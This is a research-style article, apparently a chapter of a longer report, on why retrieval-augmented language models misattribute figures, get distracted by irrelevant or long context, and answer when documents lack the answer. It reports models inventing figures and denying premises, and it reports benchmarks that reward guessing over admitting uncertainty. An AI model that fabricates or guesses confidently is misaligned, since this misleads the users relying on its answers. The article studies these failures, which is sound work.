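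To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They replaced the model's last-token activations on the first prompt with those from the second, just before the model retrieved the answer.

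The model's answer then shows what those activations contained. If they contained Ann's position, the answer is "jam", the second item in Tim's list, because Ann was second in hers. If they contained her name, the answer is "ale", which belongs to Ann in Tim's list. If they contained a pointer to the answer word, the answer is "pie". If the replacement has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

When a small Gemma model was given a list of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined its answers for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the positional signal was spread over several neighboring groups, and many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the intended one. The other two mechanisms gave much sharper signals, which partly compensated for this. A mathematical model combining all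 three matched the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

A long table of similar rows could therefore cause errors even if the model has read every row. But the experiments used lists with no repeated names or items. In company records, "employees" and "Germany" may appear in every version of a policy, so a lookup by these words could match several figures. The experiments also altered the model's activations instead of collecting ordinary mistakes, so they show how the lookup works but not how often it fails in an office.

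### How weak binding turns 180 into 160

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each hotel limit's score depends on how well the model has bound it to the country, employee group and year in the question. A match on country or group adds 2 points. A match on the year adds 2 points if the model has bound the year firmly to the limit, but only 0.2 if the binding is weak. Because of the bias toward later text, the 2025 policy gets a bonus of 0.4 and the contractor policy, which comes after it, gets 0.8.

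| Figure | What matches | Bonus | Score, firm binding | Probability | Score, weak binding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | country, group, year | 0 | 6.0 | 0.67 | 4.2 | 0.40 |
| 160 | country, group | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 4.4 | 0.48 |
| 140 | country, year | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.12 |

With firm binding, 180 ranks well ahead of 160. With weak binding, the 2026 policy has almost no advantage over the 2025 one, and a small preference for later text is enough to put 160 first. The model has processed both figures correctly and linked both to the limit for employees in Germany, but the link between each figure and its year is too weak. Lowering the temperature would make the wrong answer more likely, because 160 now ranks first.

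A year may be harder to bind to a figure than a country is because of how people lay out documents. The word "Germany" is usually in the same row as the figure, while "2026" may appear only in a heading several hundred tokens earlier. A company could test this by writing the year next to every figure and asking the same question again. If the mistake disappears while the same passages remain in the context, weak binding to the year was probably the cause.

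### When one value has many versions

The hotel policy has two versions, but a stock level or a project's delivery date may change dozens of times in one log. To test how models handle this, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave them a stream of updates that repeatedly assigned new values to the same keys, then asked for the last value of each key. Psychologists use similar tests to study proactive interference, in which older memories make newer ones harder to recall.

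Accuracy fell toward zero as the number of updates grew. The decline was log-linear, so each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 2 to 4 updates lowers accuracy by five points, going from 100 to 200 also lowers it by about five. Early updates therefore reduce accuracy more per update than later ones, and old values can cause errors even in a fairly short log.

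The wrong answers came from values that later updates had replaced. The final values came right before the question, so distance could not explain the errors. Telling the models to ignore the earlier updates helped only a little. These results fit the binding explanation well, because every value was linked to the same key and only the order of the updates showed which one was current.

The test was harder than most office work because its values had no dates or version numbers to tell them apart. It also used models from 2025 or earlier, so the shape of the decline is more informative than its exact level. An assistant with a calculator or database could avoid the problem by sorting the updates by time and returning the last one.

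### When a common association hides a rare one

A model can also mix up facts it learned in training. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when a prompt calls up both common and rare knowledge, the common association can crowd out the rare one, so the model gives details that belong to the better-known case. They call this overshadowing. It can happen even if every sentence in the training data is true, because it depends on how often the model has seen each association.

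The hallucination rate rises linearly with the logarithm of how much more common the dominant knowledge is, so going from 10 times to 100 times as common adds about as much to the rate as going from 100 times to 1,000 times. The rate also rises with the logarithms of the model's size and of the relative length of the shared part of the text. If a long description fits two people and only one word distinguishes them, that word has to outweigh the rest of the description for the model to pick the right person.

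Suppose a company's staff directory lists an accountant called Michael Jordan but does not say where he studied. If someone asks about his degree, an assistant might name the University of North Carolina, where the basketball player studied, because it filled the gap with what it learned about him in training. Few employees have such famous names, but many products, projects and internal committees share a name with something better known.

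Overshadowing doesn't explain every mix-up between people. In Hu and colleagues' tests with pairs of scientists, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

### Right number, wrong account

Current models rarely miscopy a number from readable text, but they still sometimes misidentify what a number refers to. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about company filings, with search as their only tool. For each number in an answer, a program checked separately whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source and whether the number referred to what the answer said it did. A number that passed the first check but failed the second was a "right number, wrong account" error.

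One such error resembled the hotel example. Asked about Microsoft's debt at the end of the 2026 fiscal year, DeepSeek gave 7,832, a figure from a first-quarter report, instead of the correct 9,227. In another case, Claude read 542 dollars as thousands of dollars and reported it as 0.54 million.

| Share of checked numbers | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and arithmetic matched the source | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
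| Right number, wrong account, all filings | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Right number, wrong account, financial statements only | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Right number, wrong account, reports of shareholdings only | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

The rates were low for ordinary financial statements and much higher for Form 13F, on which investment managers report the shares they hold. The hardest questions were about the combined holding of a group of related firms, so the agent had to bring together several filings and decide which entries counted. Fewer than half of the numbers in these answers referred to the right thing, compared with at least 88% for questions about a single firm.

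The typical mistake was presenting one firm's holding as the whole group's. GPT-6 Astra gave the Point72 group's holding in the games company Take-Two as 256 shares. One firm in the group held that many, but the group held 2,854,645. Claude made a similar mistake with Prudential's holding in Broadcom, giving about 23.2 million shares instead of 28.5 million. In 86 of the 172 wrong-account errors on group questions, the answer was one firm's own figure.

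Some of these errors have causes other than binding. The search often missed some of the filings, and a model given only one firm's holding cannot add up the rest, although it could say that the total is incomplete. The category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Even without the cases identified only by a wrong calculated result, wrong-account errors make up 54% to 72% of the remaining failures, depending on the model.

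The exact rates depend on the checking program. When Zhu and colleagues corrected faults in an early version, the share of Claude's numbers that passed the second check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, though Claude's answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst later reviewed a sample of 152 failures and found wrong-account errors in 131. The group results come from only nine groups of firms. It is well established that current models make this mistake, but 6% and 18% aren't reliable estimates of a particular company's error rate.

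The same failure can occur with text instead of numbers when models answer medical questions. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studied answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Under the conditions most likely to cause this error, its rate ranged from 8% to 87% across 13 models. Models with additional medical training had some of the highest rates. In a deployed system, the rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs, and 13.6% for recently approved drugs.

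To find the cause, Caruzzo and colleagues also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The misattributions disappeared, but the models made up evidence instead. This suggests that confusion between two names is not the only explanation. When a model is expected to answer, it may use the closest evidence available, or make some up if there is none. Recently approved drugs would be especially vulnerable, since a search is likely to find less about them and more about older alternatives.

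### A check that accepted the wrong company

Mix-ups are hard to catch because each part of the answer can come from a real source. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) describe two examples from their research prototype, which answers questions about public companies. When they asked on November 6, 2026, how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the system reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the quarter before. Those figures came from a sample file about AMD, another chipmaker. The system also used AMD sample data to answer a question about the tone of Alphabet's annual report.

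Both answers passed the system's verification on the first attempt. The verification program checked that every cited source existed and that every number appeared in notes calculated from the data, but not whether the notes were about the company in the question. The system displayed a confidence of 0.87 both times, but that number referred to its choice of processing route, not to the answer.

One component of the prototype still read the AMD file whichever company the user asked about, so the right record never reached the context. By the criterion used here, that is a retrieval error, so the main fault was in retrieval and not in Mistral-7B, the language model that wrote the answers. A typical note gave the revenue and the quarter without naming a company, so the model had little to connect the figure to except the name in the question. Other passages did mention game consoles, which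 are a poor fit for Alphabet, and the chart was labeled as sample data.

These two cases come from an unfinished prototype, and Rajpurohit and colleagues already knew about the sample file. The cases show how such an error can pass a check, but not how often this happens. A separate experiment on 60 questions about real filings supports the point about checking. The researchers changed one figure in the passage that Mistral-7B received. A check against the altered passage caught 35% of the resulting errors, while a check against the original caught 77%. Asking the model the same question five times did not expose the problem, because its answers agreed with one another about as much as before, even though accuracy fell from 50% to zero.

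A check for conflation has to compare the subject of the question with the subject of the source. Caruzzo and colleagues built such a check for the drug answers. It found 98.7% of the misattributions, and 97.0% of its warnings were correct.

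## Why do irrelevant passages and long contexts make answers worse?

Suppose the search finds the 2026 travel policy for employees but neither the 2025 policy nor the contractor policy. The rest of the context is the canteen notice and a guide to booking hotels in Germany, which mentions no limits. No passage now contains a conflicting figure, but the extra text can still make the answer worse by distracting the model, moving the policy to a place where the model uses it less well, or simply making the context longer. With ordinary documents, all three happen at once, so only controlled experiments can separate their effects.

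### Passages that do not contain the answer

In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), adding irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems sharply reduced models' accuracy. An invented example is a question about the price of six pens that also mentions the shopkeeper's age. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made the drop smaller. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the added facts more precisely and found that models chose wrong steps more often and also made more arithmetic mistakes. The harm therefore goes beyond using irrelevant facts in the calculation.

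Some irrelevant passages do much more harm than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question and a single passage that does not answer it. They told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacked the answer, and read off the probability of that reply:

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question, p is the passage and DE is the distracting effect. In an invented example, a model abstains with probability 0.98 when it sees the canteen notice and 0.30 when it sees the booking guide, so the notice scores 0.02 and the guide 0.70. A passage would also score high if the model answered from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues used the measure only to compare passages for the same question. The passages ranked in much the same order across models, which suggests that the effect depends mostly on the passage.

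They then added such passages to a prompt that already contained the right one. Seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered 79% to 84% of the questions correctly from the right passage alone. Adding a passage that scored below 0.2 lowered their accuracy by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, and adding one that scored above 0.8 lowered it by about 6 to 11 points. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Part of that drop may come from rival answers, because some of the test passages presented a wrong answer as false or uncertain.

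A better search can make the remaining irrelevant passages more harmful. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, raised the average distracting effect in the top five. A stronger search removes the canteen notice, which the model would easily ignore, but may keep the booking guide because it also deals with hotels, employees and Germany. Those shared topics can mislead the search and are likely to mislead the model too.

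This means that distractors are common in practice. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results. A better search is still worth having, because it also finds the right passage more often.

### When random documents seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported an exception in which adding random documents to four retrieved ones raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 35%. Random documents from Reddit worked as well as ones from Wikipedia.

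In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from adding random documents and found that they came mostly from fewer formatting failures. The original prompt required an answer of at most five tokens, and the program cut every reply off after 15. Under these settings, Llama 3 answered 15% of questions correctly from the right passage alone and 69% when 12 random documents came before it. With the right passage alone, about 74% of its replies were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "extract max 5 tokens", and adding the random documents made these less common.

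Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' own chat format, allowed answers of up to 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the instruction for declining to answer. Llama 3 now scored 87% with the right passage alone and 85% with 14 random documents. Four other models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. With a different instruction, one of them, Qwen2.5, still gained about 2 points from random text.

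The benefit therefore looks largely like an artifact of the settings, though some doubt remains. The new settings were tested only on prompts with the right passage next to the question, whereas the 35% gain came from ordinary search results. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that gain with the original prompt but did not repeat the test with the improved prompt.

Their reproduction also shows how much the content of the added passages matters when the length is similar. Under the original settings, Llama 2 scored 56% when given the right passage and ten random ones, but 37% when the ten were on the question's topic without answering it.

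### Where the right passage stands

Nelson Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models used a document best when it came first or last in the context. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues repeated the test with recent models. For each of 500 questions, they gave the model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tried that document in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did slightly worse when the document was in the middle. When the DeepSeek models reasoned before answering, their results varied less with position. The gap was sometimes larger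 in other languages. For example, it was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

A gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500, and chance alone would produce a small gap between the best and worst of five positions. So the effect of position has almost disappeared for the strongest models in this test. But the test was fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were random and mostly unrelated to the question.

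In 2025 tests with real search results, a passage's position had little effect on the answers. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that a bad position reduces the influence of distracting passages as well as the right one. Elaborate methods for putting passages in the positions the model uses best did no better than shuffling them.

Where the task itself appears in the context still matters a great deal. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a math problem among 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems when they were at the end of the context but only 8% when they were in the middle. Three of four newer models stayed within 6 points of their end-of-context scores, but the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%. When the surrounding problems came without worked solutions, all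 four lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested.

In many of these failures, the model had apparently solved a different problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. The results are little evidence of how well models find a fact in a policy, and each is based on only 50 problems, but they are a good reason not to put an employee's question between documents. In a shorter context of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal score.

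Language models may use the middle of a long context poorly because of how transformers are designed. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically and argues that it exists before any training. The last tokens have a direct route to the prediction through the residual stream, and the first tokens can influence it through every token that follows them, but tokens in the middle have neither advantage. In one small model, the weakness grew during the first 100 steps of training.

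But later training can reduce this effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the model Hunyuan-A13B during extra training on long texts. At first, the model was especially poor at predicting the right answer when the relevant passage was 30% to 80% of the way through the context. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued, which fits the small gaps that Li and colleagues found in large models.

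### How long the context is

Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, for its report *Context Rot* and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. But longer inputs usually also contain more distracting text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the distraction and keep the length.

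The researchers split each problem into the evidence and the question, and put filler between them. The filler was first a series of essays, then blank space. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. The evidence and the question kept the position numbers they would have had with the filler in place, so to the model they were still far apart.

To check that the model could find the evidence, Du and colleagues separately asked it to recite the problem word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy at answering them was about 24% lower than without filler. Masking the filler did not remove the loss:

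| Task | Llama, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97% | −50 points | 66% | −34 points |
| School arithmetic | 86% | −20 points | 65% | −15 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% | −21 points | 54% | −12 points |
| Write a short program | 57% | −50 points | 35% | −8 points |

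Distance between the evidence and the question can't be the whole explanation either. When Du and colleagues put the evidence right next to the question, with the blank space in front of both, scores still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 1 on multiple-choice questions and none on the addition task.

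Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Masking the same text lowered its accuracy by about 46 points. Masking creates a long gap in the position numbers that never occurred in the model's training, and the gap itself seems to reduce accuracy.

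Blank space, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler possible, is also a poor substitute for neutral text. The same small model scored 59.1% on multiple-choice questions without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space.

Liu's result is strong evidence that length alone can be nearly harmless when a model is looking up a fact, but it comes from small models and one artificial task, and one of the five models did lose some accuracy with neutral text. For problems that require reasoning, none of these studies compared masked and visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens, so the losses Du and colleagues found at 30,000 tokens may come partly from length and partly from the unusual filler.

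Du and colleagues showed that a model can have the evidence in a long prompt and still fail to use it. They asked Mistral to copy out the relevant text, then gave it only that copy and the question in a new prompt. When the original prompt included 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. But the new prompt removed both the essays' content and their length, so the test doesn't show which had lowered accuracy.

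*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) used a harder test to evaluate eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. Its long prompts describe scientific papers and the references between them, and the model must work out whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. Neither the kind of filler text nor a higher reasoning setting reliably changed accuracy.

The number of steps mattered much more. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions and mostly answered no, even though every fact they needed was in the context. Four of the eight models never correctly counted all the papers that such chains connect to a given one. Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop following the citations before they reach the answer. Some failures on long prompts therefore seem to come from having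 to connect many facts.

### How other text can dilute attention

The most common explanation for these losses starts from the fact that an attention head computes its weights with softmax, so they always add up to 1. The weight on the right token is:

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ_j exp(s_j))

Here s* is the head's score for the right token and the s_j are its scores for all the others. Every additional token increases the denominator and so reduces the right token's weight, an effect called attention dilution.

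In the following invented example, the token "180" in the travel policy has a score of 10, so exp(s*) is about 22,026.

| Other tokens in the context | Their sum in the denominator | Weight on "180" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tokens with score 0 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 30,000 unrelated tokens with score 0 | 30,000 | 0.42 |
| 30,000 unrelated tokens with score −2 | 4,060 | 0.84 |
| 950 unrelated tokens with score 0 and 50 on-topic tokens with score 7 | 55,782 | 0.28 |

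An on-topic token with a score of 7 takes as much attention weight as about 1,100 unrelated tokens with a score of 0, so fifty words from the booking guide can do more harm than 29,000 extra words about the canteen. A head that scores unrelated text slightly lower, at −2, keeps most of its weight on the right figure even in a long context.

The formula also predicts that the first few distractors do the most damage. If 10% of the 1,000 tokens are on-topic, the weight on "180" falls from 0.96 to 0.17. Making the other 90% on-topic only lowers it further to 0.02, because the denominator is already large. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found this pattern in contexts of 128,000 tokens. They gradually replaced easy filler with on-topic passages that did not contain the answer. In one test, the first 10% of these passages caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss of accuracy,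 compared with the 10% expected from an even decline. Removing only some of the on-topic passages should therefore help little, and Gao and colleagues found that accuracy recovered substantially only when almost none remained.

Dilution can thus explain why on-topic passages do more harm, why random documents have little effect and why lookups in neutral text are nearly perfect. Direct measurements give it more limited support. Across 126,473 trials, Liu found that the attention left on the right statement explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while length explained at most 8%. But most of the large losses occurred when another statement gave a different code for the same word. Without a conflicting statement, losses were small and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu also did not test whether altering the attention changed the answers.

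In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) intervened on models given irrelevant text that contained no competing answer. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin". A small set of attention heads had shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence, and they supported "Berlin" less mainly because they drew less from the question. When the researchers stopped about ten heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to irrelevant text, the models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks because of that text.

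This is causal evidence that irrelevant text does harm by drawing attention away, at least in the five open models examined, although 43% of the loss remained. In the "Berlin" example, the answer came from the model's memory, so the effect could differ when a model reads a policy. Text without the answer can also help if it shows what kind of answer is wanted. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but it favored "Spanish" when a sentence about the language of Russia came first.

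Diluted attention can't account for some findings. Masked filler receives no attention, so it cannot dilute anything, yet Du and colleagues measured large losses with it, as did Liu. The attention formula doesn't explain why the middle of a context should be weaker, unless the scores depend on position. A model that stops partway along a chain of citations may also have read each link correctly.

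Dilution of the right passage also cannot explain why models in Roig's test fabricated more often in longer contexts, because his trap questions had no right passage. The distracting effect may be the reason. A longer context holds more documents, so it is more likely to include one that resembles an answer closely enough to stop the model from abstaining. Roig did not vary length and content separately, so this remains a conjecture.

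## Why does it answer when the documents do not contain the answer?

In the hotel example, the assistant invented a limit of 200 euros for Norway instead of abstaining. Distracting passages are one reason models fail to abstain. Another is how developers score and train models. A third may be an internal mechanism by which a familiar name switches off the model's default refusal.

### When a context is sufficient

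A search for the Norwegian limit would probably rank the 2026 travel policy for employees first, although it gives no figure for Norway. To identify cases like this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it supports at least one plausible answer.

A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as an amount of money for a question about a hotel limit. It doesn't have to be true, so a policy with a misprinted limit still counts as sufficient context. A system can therefore check whether the context is sufficient before it replies, without being given the right answer.

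The definition allows a model to combine facts but not to invent the link between them. If one passage says that Norway has the same limit as Denmark and another gives the Danish limit, the context is sufficient for Norway. Without the first passage, it is insufficient, even if a reader might guess that the two countries share a limit. Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. If an employee asks about Germany without naming a year, a context that gives both 180 and 160 euros is sufficient only if it also shows which figure applies.

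To test whether a program could apply the definition, people labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts, many of them deliberately difficult. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the known right answer appeared in the context matched them 81% of the time. Joren and colleagues then had Gemini label about 1,450 questions from three public datasets, FreshQA, Musique and HotpotQA. It labeled more than half of the contexts in Musique and in HotpotQA insufficient.

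### Do documents encourage guessing?

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, Google's open model, answered far more questions wrongly when given context that lacked the answer than when given no context. The error rate was 66.1% with insufficient context and 10.2% with none.

However, the first percentage covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. This difference can't explain the whole gap. Even in FreshQA, the dataset with the smallest share of insufficient contexts, 22.6% of the questions had insufficient context. If every wrong answer without context had been to one of those questions, the error rate on them would have been only about 45%.

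Other models also abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. But these rates include questions that the documents did answer, where abstaining less is an improvement. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a dataset of questions whose answers change over time, so a model without documents had good reason to abstain.

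The results for the 115 pairs that people had labeled separate the two cases:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient context, so one answer changes those rates by about two percentage points. Still, Claude made few mistakes when the context contained the answer and many when it didn't. This fits Roig's finding that a model's skill at finding facts is a poor predictor of how often it fabricates them.

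On the three public datasets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. They had often learned the answer in training. Some questions needed only a yes or no, which a model could guess, and some contexts supplied one fact that the model could combine with another from memory. A model is much less likely to have learned a company's unpublished hotel limit or to guess it correctly, so answering just as readily would produce more errors.

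### What newer models do

In an early test, *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), six models were given passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. They were told to reply with a fixed sentence if the documents held too little information. Even when refusals in other wordings were counted, the best rejection rates were 45% in English and 43.33% in Chinese. One model, asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, answered with information about the 2018 games. The RGB benchmark, as it is known, is now mainly of historical interest.

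*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a much larger test from October 2026, covered 27 models. It used the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*, which keeps gaining new items. The models could search the wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned facts from pages created later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The older pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

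Thakur and colleagues counted an abstention as correct only if the model admitted that it didn't know. When asked how many points copper horse armor provides, Llama 3.3 70B, without a search, invented a figure of 8. The answer is 4. Qwen3 32B, with search, replied that the armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, and they don't accept it as an abstention because the model cannot know what the game has added since it was trained. Similarly, if a company's documents give no hotel limit for Norway, a model can say so, but the claim that there is no limit is unsupported and could lead an employee to book any hotel.

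| | No search | One search | Up to two further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Here, documents made models more likely to abstain, which seems to contradict the result for Gemma. The increase remained when premise denials also counted as abstentions, so stricter scoring does not explain it. But the questions were different. Thakur and colleagues asked about things that the models could not have learned in training, and a list of four kinds of armor makes the absence of a fifth fairly obvious. Documents therefore do not always encourage guessing. However, *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites work from the same year in which search reduced abstention on unanswerable questions.

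Additional passages, however, consistently reduced abstention in the *Minecraft* test. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the average rate of correct abstention, and so did letting the model search again. Adding both a reranker and a step that rewrites the question lowered it for all 12 models tested. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. Further searches then retrieved a passage about Magma Cubes, which was similar enough that the model answered from it.

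This is a risk for systems that keep searching until they have enough context. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes such a system for companies, which breaks up complex questions and searches repeatedly for sufficient context. The *Minecraft* results show why a model's judgment of whether passages are sufficient needs separate testing. They don't show that this system fails, because the procedure in that test was simpler and relied on the model's own judgment.

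Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. Without search, turning on reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that could run with or without it, mostly because models denied the question's premise where they had previously admitted they didn't know the answer. With search, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

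Clear instructions can help a model decline when the documents lack the answer. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models were told to write "No answer" when the context lacked evidence. Given several passages, Llama 3.1 correctly judged whether a question was answerable in 83% of cases. But instructions can also make a model too cautious. When Thakur and colleagues tried another benchmark's stricter prompt, which allowed answers only from the context, models declined many questions they could have answered.

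### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A guess with a 30% chance of being right adds 0.3 points on average, while abstaining adds nothing. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of two models with the same knowledge, where the one that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores the one that admits uncertainty and never hallucinates.

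A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if this expression is above zero, which means:

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and zero for an error.

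| Penalty for an error | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for a guess that is 30% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

Kalai and colleagues found an example in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and it declined the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from declining more often rather than from being less able to answer.

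Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench may still favor guessing, because on its ten-point scale a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some problems gets 5 or 6, and those problems can include hallucinations.

### What happens when the penalty is stated

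Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5, to see how scoring affects the case for using it. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

They ran the test with ordinary questions and with questions that stated how the answers would score, which they call an open rubric. When the rubric said that errors carried no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. GPT-5's average scores were:

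| Scoring | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, question does not mention scoring | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Penalty of 1, question does not mention scoring | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| No penalty, stated in the question | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Penalty of 1, stated in the question | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The safeguard looks like a mistake when judged by ordinary accuracy, shown in the first row. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out, even though it greatly reduced errors. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard improved the score both with and without a penalty, and the other three models showed the same pattern.

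Telling GPT-5 the penalty for an error also raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 before any check, so it could abstain more when given a reason. But it still didn't abstain enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

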